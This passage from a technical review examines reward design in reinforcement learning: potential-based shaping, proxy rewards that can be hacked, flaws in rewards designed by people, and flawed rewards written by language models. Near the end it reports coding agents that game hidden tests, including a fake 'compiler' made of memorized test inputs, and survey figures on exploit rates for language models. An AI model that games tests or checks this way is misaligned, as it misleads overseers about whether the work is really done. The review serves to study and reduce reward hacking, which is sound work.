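The equivalence also explains why this kind of shaping is safe. The potential is an initial guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. Training doesn't correct the plain bonus for stepping forward, because that bonus is part of the experience the system learns from.

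Wiewiora notes that when the initial Q-values are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Initial values that are too high avoid this problem in environments without randomness. A poor potential can therefore make learning much slower without changing the best policy. Wiewiora proved the equivalence between potentials and initial Q-values for algorithms that store each estimate separately in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds unchanged for neural networks.

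### Where the episode stops

The telescoping sum leaves a last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), and in a task that ends this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering one of them earns 100 and entering the other earns nothing, but a badly chosen potential gives the worthless state 1,000 and the valuable one only 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are:

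valuable state: 100 + 10γ

worthless state: 1,000γ

The worthless state yields more reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, a range that includes almost any value a designer would choose. If the task continued, the system would lose the 1,000 on leaving that state, but the episode ends there.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. The same state may therefore need a potential of zero in one episode but keep its usual potential in another. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward for the last step, but that does not work because the system then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, where the same problem can occur.

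*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that even adding the same number to every reward can change the best behaviour for this reason. In a task that never ends, every policy gains the same amount. But if the designer of the corridor adds 2 to every reward in place of the bonus, the reward for each step becomes 1 instead of −1, and the system collects more of these rewards by staying away from the goal. With γ = 0.999, wandering forever is worth 1,000 and heading for the goal is worth about 104.

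### Potentials that change during training

Designers often don't know a good potential in advance and want the program to improve it during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if the program adds a state's current potential when the system arrives there and subtracts the same number when the system leaves, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. The terms then cancel as before, and the potential never has to converge. However, shaping is no longer equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values, since those can't reflect later changes.

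Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use this result to train simulated robots. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and the program learns a potential from its answers. Using those answers directly as the reward could let the robot learn to exploit the model's mistakes. With a potential, the mistakes should only slow learning down. They found that even inaccurate judgements could speed up learning. They set the potential to zero in final states and kept it below the reward for success, so that finishing the task always remained attractive.

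Their program also stores past steps and reuses them for learning. Whenever the potential changes, it recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps. Bahrpeyma explains that a program must not combine an old potential for the state the system left with a newer one for the state it entered, because then the terms would no longer cancel.

Dynamic potential-based advice, a more ambitious method, was meant to turn any advice, such as a reward of 1 for every move to the right, into a safe shaping reward. The method learned a potential whose changes would come to match that advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, one of whom had helped design the method, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that it could change the best policy, contrary to what its designers had believed.

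The potential in this method depended on the action as well as the state, so shaping shifted the Q-values of actions in the same state by different amounts, which can change their order. To undo this, the program has to add the current potential back before it compares the actions. The designers thought only the initial potential mattered, and since it was zero, they added nothing back.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four cells with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The system did not learn the shortest route, even when it explored more. Earlier tests had used only helpful advice, so nobody had noticed the problem. When the researchers corrected the method, the system found the best policy despite the bad advice, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with none.

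They then proposed an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged. The advice influences which actions the system chooses early in training, and this influence fades to zero. The method worked with both good and bad advice. However, they made the influence fade faster when the advice was bad, and a designer outside an experiment may not know how good the advice is.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

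The theorem is about which policies are best, but a training run of limited length may not find one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used a task of crossing a 25-by-25 grid to test what should be the ideal potential, the exact value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in every state earns exactly 0 and all the others earn less.

When the Q-values all started at 1 or all started at −1, the system had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action, possibly several times, to identify the best one. Starting at −1, an inferior action could look good because the system had tried it and raised its value above −1. Starting at 0 was much faster, but the results took a long time to stabilize. Starting at 0.01 solved that problem. The best policy was the same in all four cases.

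A potential can penalize progress in the short run. Suppose the corridor has 200 cells, with a potential of three times the cell number and γ = 0.99. A step forward from cell 99 earns 0.99 × 300 − 297 = 0 in added reward. From cell 150, it earns −1.53. Waiting there earns −4.5 and stepping back about −7.5, so moving forward is still the best choice and the theorem still holds. But a system that starts every action's estimated value at 0 will at first rate the step forward below the actions it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously gives the wrong signal for some small changes.

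### A flawed base reward stays flawed

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward, whether or not that policy is what the designers want. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which a simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug.

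Osei's true objective was the number of units of dirt the robot put in the bin. The base reward came from a cheap sensor that counted cells that did not look dirty, so the robot earned 1 whenever it emptied or covered a dirty cell. To help the robot learn, Osei added a potential-based reward for getting closer to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when it was carrying dirt.

After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two of the dirty cells and delivered nothing. The sensor counted 23 clean-looking cells out of 24, but the true reward was 0. Since the count had started at 20, a third cell must have stopped looking dirty. The robot had probably picked up that dirt and kept it, although Osei's tally includes only the two covered cells.

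This loophole came from the base reward, not the shaping reward. Covering dirt takes one action and leaves the robot free to move on, while delivering it requires a trip to the bin that earns nothing more from the sensor. Covering was therefore the better strategy under the base reward, and potential-based shaping is designed to preserve that advantage. In CoastRunners, the score was the base reward, so using a potential to guide the boat along the course would still have left circling in the lagoon as its best policy.

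The experiment is limited as evidence because Osei built the loophole on purpose and trained on a single layout, so the result does not show how often such flaws occur. Osei also did no comparison run without shaping, so the case against blaming the shaping reward depends on the theorem. The theorem requires the potential to be set to zero when an episode ends, and Osei does not mention doing this for episodes that stopped after 40 steps. But with the settings used, the leftover term was worth only about 0.03 per cell of distance at the start of an episode, compared with 1 for covering a dirty cell.

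Osei then added two penalties, one for covering dirt and one for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The program also learned from examples of genuine cleaning, because the robot was unlikely to discover the long route to the bin by chance. In an earlier version, new experience had overwritten these examples, and the robot's results had fallen back towards those of the first robot. With the penalties and a protected set of examples, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei writes that it also stopped abandoning dirt, but the figures include one penalty and no covering, so the robot must still have been carrying a unit at the end.

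The penalties worked because they accounted for the whole gap between the sensor and the true objective. Every unit of dirt that disappeared from the sensor's view was delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession, which gives an exact equation:

sensor reward = units delivered + units covered + units still carried

Subtracting the last two terms from the sensor reward leaves the number of units delivered, which is the true objective. Osei's penalties were twice the size of those two terms. Adding them gave the reward more terms and made it measure the task better. The penalties could not have been potential-based, because they were meant to change which policy was best. Osei could write them because every way of cheating the sensor was known, and does not claim that such an exact equation exists in other environments.

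## Does leaving terms out of a reward make it safe?

Osei's cleaning robot did better once its reward had two more terms. A designer could instead reward only part of the task, hoping that a narrower reward gives the system less to exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined a strict standard of safety for proxy rewards and proved that a reward with something missing almost never meets it. But a reward that is slightly wrong in any other way almost never meets it either.

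### What makes a reward unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true objective, which they also treat as a reward. If J is a policy's expected return, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A change from π to π′ would then look like progress during training and make the result worse.

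Two kinds of proxy pass this test easily. One is *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order. The other is constant, so every policy earns the same return. An agent learns nothing from a constant reward, and an equivalent one captures every distinction the designers care about. A useful simplification would lie between the two and leave out some distinctions without reversing any.

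Whether such a proxy exists depends on how rewards add up to a return. A policy's *visit count* for a state and an action is the average number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by γ per step. The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by its visit count. It is therefore linear in the visit counts, so increasing the count for a given state and action by one always changes the return by the same amount.

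Suppose a robot can sweep, mop or wait at each step, in a room that never changes. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visit counts always total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The true reward is 2 for sweeping and 1 for mopping. One designer leaves mopping out and gives 1 for sweeping. Another includes both tasks but gets the weights wrong, giving 1 for sweeping and 1.1 for mopping.

| Policy | Sweeping | Mopping | True return | Sweeping-only reward | Two-term reward |
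|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8.4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 6.1 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 9.7 |
| Always sweep | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Always mop | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both proxies are hackable, because moving from A to B raises the sweeping-only return but lowers the true return, and moving from A to C raises the two-term return but also lowers the true one.

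A graph with sweeping on one axis and mopping on the other shows why this is hard to avoid. All policies with the same true return as A lie on one straight line, and all those with the same proxy return as A lie on another. Unless the two lines coincide, they cross at A and leave a wedge in which the proxy return is higher than A's and the true return is lower. A smaller error narrows the wedge but doesn't close it. If a designer set the reward at 2.1 for sweeping and 1 for mopping, giving up 2.05 mops for one extra sweep would raise the proxy return by 0.05 and lower the true return by 0.05.

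The argument works only if the lines are straight. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by one of the researchers, describes two curves that differ but never move in opposite directions, because one stays flat for a stretch while the other rises. A return can't flatten out partway.

### All policies, or only a few

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, then two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, only those that are nearly deterministic, or only those close to a given starting policy. Each of these sets contains a small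 region where the probabilities can vary freely, which leaves enough room for a wedge.

The result changes if we compare only finitely many policies. Suppose the robot must always sweep, always mop or always wait. The sweeping-only reward gives these policies 10, 0 and 0. This reward doesn't distinguish mopping from waiting, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable here.

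Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy of this kind exists for essentially any finite set of policies. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to switch order. The two must tie before they switch, and the reward at that point is the proxy. In the example, lowering the reward for mopping from 1 to 0 makes mopping tie with waiting, and lowering it further would put waiting ahead.

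*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If the only policies were to mop never, half the time or always, any reward could only rise, fall or stay level along the whole line.

According to the summary, the finite result is unlikely to help much in practice, because the proxy may differ only slightly from the true reward. Training also usually changes action probabilities by small amounts, so it moves through a continuous range of policies.

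### Which rooms can a cleaning reward ignore?

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reversed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, over bedroom and kitchen |
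| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, over kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the first row. To raise the proxy return, the robot has to clean at least one more of the other rooms, which gains 1, and it can lose at most 1 by neglecting the kitchen. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the robot can lose 2 while gaining 1. In the last two rows, the proxy includes every room but ignores differences in their value. This is harmless unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

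Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are acceptable if everything omitted matters less, in total, than any single thing the reward includes. This works when the included rooms have equal values but can fail when they differ. Suppose the true values of cleaning three rooms are 3, 2 and 1.5, and the proxy omits only the last, which is worth less than either of the others. Cleaning the first room alone then earns a proxy reward of 3, while cleaning the other two earns only 2, even though their true value is 3.5. The rule should instead compare the omitted value with the smallest possible improvement in proxy reward, which here is the difference of 1 between the first two rooms.

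Even an unhackable reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will clean every room. In the first row, the robot earns nothing for the kitchen and may never clean it. It could also switch from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom. The true return would then fall from 2 to 1 while the proxy return stayed at 1. The reward still meets the definition of unhackable because the proxy return did not rise.

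The proxy in the first row also stops being safe if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy return rises to 1 but the true return falls to 1.

### Why simpler is not safer as a general law

The theorem applies regardless of how many terms a reward has or how often the system receives it. This is a problem for Yang and colleagues' argument that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. A reward with one term is unhackable if that term ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, as in the switch puzzle, but if the term is slightly wrong, the reward fails the same test as a slightly wrong reward with twenty terms.

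For example, suppose a model's reward is sparse and has only one term, which is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The checker also accepts one particular wrong answer. At first the model is right 60 percent of the time and never gives that wrong answer. Later it is right 50 percent of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 20 percent of the time. Its average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.7 while its accuracy has fallen.

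Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewarding a system only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, does not ensure that it will do nothing people object to. Such a reward is an incomplete proxy for everything people care about, and is therefore hackable. They suggest that rewards may have to encode broad human values, which could be intractable, or that designers should look for alternatives to maximizing a reward. This does not favour elaborate rewards, because a reward with many terms is also hackable if one weight is wrong.

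The theorem doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and so makes the shaped reward equivalent to the base reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves more generally that an added reward preserves the ranking under every base reward exactly when all policies earn the same return from the added reward.

According to a theorem restated in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies alike only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

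- potential-based shaping
- multiplication by a positive number
- shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, as with the left-hand and right-hand rooms in the previous section

A designer can therefore add ten potential-based terms without reversing any choice, while deleting one term from an accurate reward may reverse many.

### A harmful change may exist without training finding it

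A reward can be hackable without being hacked in training. The sweeping-only reward is hackable, since B beats A under it, but a robot fully trained on it would always sweep, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The two-term reward leads to always mopping, with a true return of 10, which is worse than A. In this case the reward with fewer terms is better. The outcome depends on whether the error is large enough to change which policy ranks first. If the reward for sweeping is 1, the reward for mopping can be anything from 0 to just under 1 and training will still favour always sweeping. Above 1, training favours always mopping and the true return halves.

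Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to visit them. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on the true objective. Switching from that policy to ordinary dishwashing would therefore count as improving the proxy reward while harming the true objective, even though no dishwashing robot will start from that policy. Skalse and colleagues propose weaker definitions that would ignore small losses or weigh each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

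Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimization does harm in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They generated pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy. They then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. So harm was common but far from universal, even though nearly any inaccurate proxy is hackable in the strict sense. The rate is weak evidence about rewards that people design, which are not random. Karwowski and colleagues also varied how many of the reward values were zero, but the 19.3 percent combines all those settings, so it doesn't show whether sparser rewards did better.

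The theorem also covers only behaviour that a reward ranks wrongly. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", such as a language model cheating at chess in a study that involved no training. If faulty rewards aren't the only cause of such cheating, changing the number of terms in the reward may not eliminate it.

### When resources are limited

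Omitting goals from a reward does more damage when they compete with the rewarded goals for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that if optimization settles on a final state in this setting, every omitted goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the system could still increase its reward by moving resources from that goal to a rewarded one.

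One of their examples is a recommendation system with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This limit makes balance efficient, since raising one goal from 9 to 10 uses far more of the budget than raising another from 1 to 2. If no goal can fall below zero and the system optimizes its reward fully, the results are:

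| Goals in the reward | Final true value |
|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 20 |
| Three | 17.3 |
| Two | 14.1 |
| One | 10 |
| All four, revenue weighted ten times as much as each other goal | 12.8 |

Each omission makes the outcome worse, contrary to the idea that simpler rewards are safer. But one badly wrong weight does more harm than leaving out two goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the second point. In its example, a system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, its best plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper shows that such rewards exist but does not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

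Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under a technical condition, the loss from an omission can be arbitrarily large. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this requires the omitted goal to have a low enough minimum, and that the condition excludes any true objective that has a worst possible value. Neth's own example has two goals, happiness x and beauty y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20 and neither goal below zero. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This slightly raises the total if the world started at 2 and 2, for a total of 4, but lowers it if the world started at 3 and 3, for a total of 6.

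Neth therefore proposes a different test. Omitting a goal eventually does harm if the goal is now above its minimum and every possible state with that goal at its minimum is worse than the present one. A designer can apply this test without measuring the true objective exactly, but needs to judge how bad it would be to neglect the omitted goal completely.

### Judging a reward by where training ends

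Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the original standard "clearly too restrictive" and instead compare policies to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy. With policy A as the base, the two-term reward is hackable by this definition and the sweeping-only reward is not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition.

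In one test, a system chose how strict a lockdown to impose in a simulated pandemic, and its proxy reward left out the political damage some decisions would cause. The base policy had a true return of −12.3. Training on the proxy without restriction lowered the true return to −29.6.

Laidlaw and colleagues then penalized the system for moving too far from the base policy's visit counts. With the best form and strength of penalty, training on the same incomplete reward raised the true return to −10.2, better than the base policy. Training on the full true reward reached −2.7, so the omission still lowered the true return. The penalty's strength would also be harder to choose in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues could compare strengths using the true return, which a designer with only a proxy can't measure.

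## What goes wrong when people or language models write rewards with many terms?

Designers usually choose some terms, guess a weight for each, train a system, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Few check the reward against a theorem first. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

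Tuning a reward's weights can take many rounds and still fail. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Five of them had no help beyond seeing how their weights scored some example flights. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and systems trained on their final rewards hit the landing pad in only 20 percent of attempts.

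### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested how trial and error affects a reward in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true objective is to maximize the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain version gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, but a designer can also reward drinking or punish hunger to speed up learning.

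The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. If the same rewards worked best in every setting, the correlation between the two rankings would be near 1. It was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates.

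They also compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best reward was the plain one for not being hungry.

An agent that does badly after such a change may simply have failed to learn, which is not specification gaming. Even so, designers who tune a reward until one algorithm behaves well learn little about how another will behave.

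### What thirty practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could in the same game. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had all used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, yet 97 percent of the participants added shaping.

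The researchers calculated the best policy under each final reward directly, so a failure to learn could not affect the result. For 16 of the 30 participants (53 percent), that policy did worse on the true objective than the best policy under the plain reward in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random between training runs, and participants tried only about four rewards each, so many may never have seen their reward fail.

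One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, which scores zero on the true objective. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough to get there and eat for ten steps before it becomes thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way, 10 × 1 at the food and 9 × −1 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time.

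Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people think about rewards. In their study, 83 percent of participants assigned rewards according to how good they judged each state to be. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, even though training maximizes the total. The bicycle and boat agents exploited the same oversight.

Tuning also led people to abandon better rewards. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

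The study covers only one small game and four numbers. But it is unusually direct evidence against unnecessary shaping, because participants could have used a plain reward that was both correct and learnable, and about half used an incorrect one instead.

A better check during tuning may help. In the Lunar Lander study, six other practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Ignoring ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so a reward that agrees on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Systems trained on these practitioners' rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent without the score. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within each, but *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had already found that the same score helped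 11 people choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers with more time and a harder problem made similar mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive simulated or real cars. They studied ten of these closely, usually with help from the papers' authors, and proposed eight checks for any reward:

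| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it prefer a crash to staying parked? | Yes for 7 of 9 rewards |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | Yes for 9 of 9 |
| Have systems learned to exploit a loophole? | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
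| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | Yes for 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash can easily score higher if the reward includes points for progress along the way. If a full trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the route, and a crash subtracts 10, the car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 10 = 40, while the parked car gets 0.

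A reward that passes this test can still tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose a finished trip scores 100 in total, staying parked 0 and a trip that ends in a crash −10. If the car finishes safely with probability p, the expected score for driving is:

100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10

This is above 0 whenever p is greater than 1/11, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on nine trips out of ten. Knox and colleagues convert such break-even points into distances. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the break-even point is one finished trip for every ten crashes, or 6 km per crash. Raising it to about 100,000 km per crash would require a penalty of about a million instead of 10.

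Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

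They think a driving reward should cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, so they don't recommend fewer terms in general. They object to terms that prescribe how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. If fuel has the right weight, a car will still burn more of it to avoid a collision. Saving fuel also has value in itself, whereas staying in lane does not, so anything the car gives up to stay in lane is a loss.

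### Loopholes that survive tuning

Despite these failures, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in how the cars had learned to drive. They suggest that trial and error had removed such loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward before publishing. In a subtler case, a racing car stayed in the centre of the track even where another line was faster, because it was rewarded for staying there.

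If they are right, the remaining loopholes should be hard to notice or should appear only when somebody trains differently. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of both from retraining Roach, a popular system for driving in a simulator. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a car earns reward by standing still. Lights in the simulator are red most of the time, and the system sometimes learned to wait through a green light to collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs it eventually dropped this habit, but the final policies still slowed down when approaching a green light.

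Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on the share of the route the car completes, worth at most 100 per trip. Minor violations such as speeding reduce the reward by a multiplier, and a crash ends the episode. They trained both versions with two batch sizes, meaning the amount of experience behind each update, and measured a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for infractions:

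| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, several added terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the system trained on Roach's reward did not drive at all on many routes, because it could collect the position and orientation rewards by standing still. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that every added component gives the system something else to exploit. But at the usual batch size, the simpler reward did worse than Roach's, which may be why earlier designers preferred the complicated one.

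The car earns the simpler reward at every step that brings it further along the route, so the comparison favours using fewer terms, not making rewards sparse. It also doesn't settle how large the penalty for a crash should be. Jaeger and colleagues subtract only 1 for a collision, so a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 and a parked car gets 0. This reward therefore also fails Knox and colleagues' second check.

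### Do more capable systems exploit flaws more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger systems exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They then trained neural networks of increasing size on each reward. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five cases the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

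In one case, a network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy reward replaced this with the average speed of all cars. Small networks let their cars merge, while large ones stopped them on the ramp. Suppose that when one car merges, all 20 cars travel at 28 metres per second. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5 even though the stopped car never arrives.

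Four of the nine rewards had the right terms but a wrong weight, and only one of these did harm as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, and four of them did harm. In these cases, a wrong measurement was at least as dangerous as a wrong weight, but nine hand-picked flaws can't establish a general rule, and longer training also lowered the true reward in one of the seemingly harmless cases. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out gaming.

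Such flaws may take relatively little feedback to fix. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the handwritten reward and learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of attempts. On tasks from Pan and colleagues, with a simulated judge, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

Later results with language models do not all show gaming increasing with capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. The gap never reached zero, and it grew with the size of the program.

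Some of the gap comes from honest mistakes and some from deliberate tricks, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues did not train the models on these tests, whereas Pan and colleagues' networks learned from the flawed reward alone. A coding agent can read the specification, and a stronger model may follow it better.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that gaming appeared only above a certain model size in one coding environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6 percent for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. That comparison is more about training than size, and the survey does not infer a general effect of scale from such figures.

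### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now design rewards too. In Eureka, a language model writes a reward as program code, the system trains agents on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Text2Reward generates reward code from a description of the environment and can also use feedback. These methods automate trial and error, but Bahrpeyma cautions that being able to write or revise reward code does not make a reward robust to exploitation.

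Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined failures of rewards written by language models in small grid worlds where an agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One common fault was a steady reward for mere activity, which they call reward flooding. In one case, the reward written by the language model included 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5 percent of the time. The other common fault was misreading the environment's interface, such as by confusing the codes for different actions.

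Their remedy is to train an agent briefly, diagnose the reward and ask the language model for a revision, up to three times. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time, the program warns of possible reward hacking. The success rates in four of the tasks, in percent, were:

| Task | Sparse reward only | Language model, one attempt | Language model, with diagnosis | Written by people |
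|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The sparse reward was nearly useless in DoorKey, where an agent rarely completes the required sequence of steps by chance, but it had the highest average in LavaGap and FourRooms. Added rewards helped when the agent could not start learning without them, and tended to hurt otherwise.

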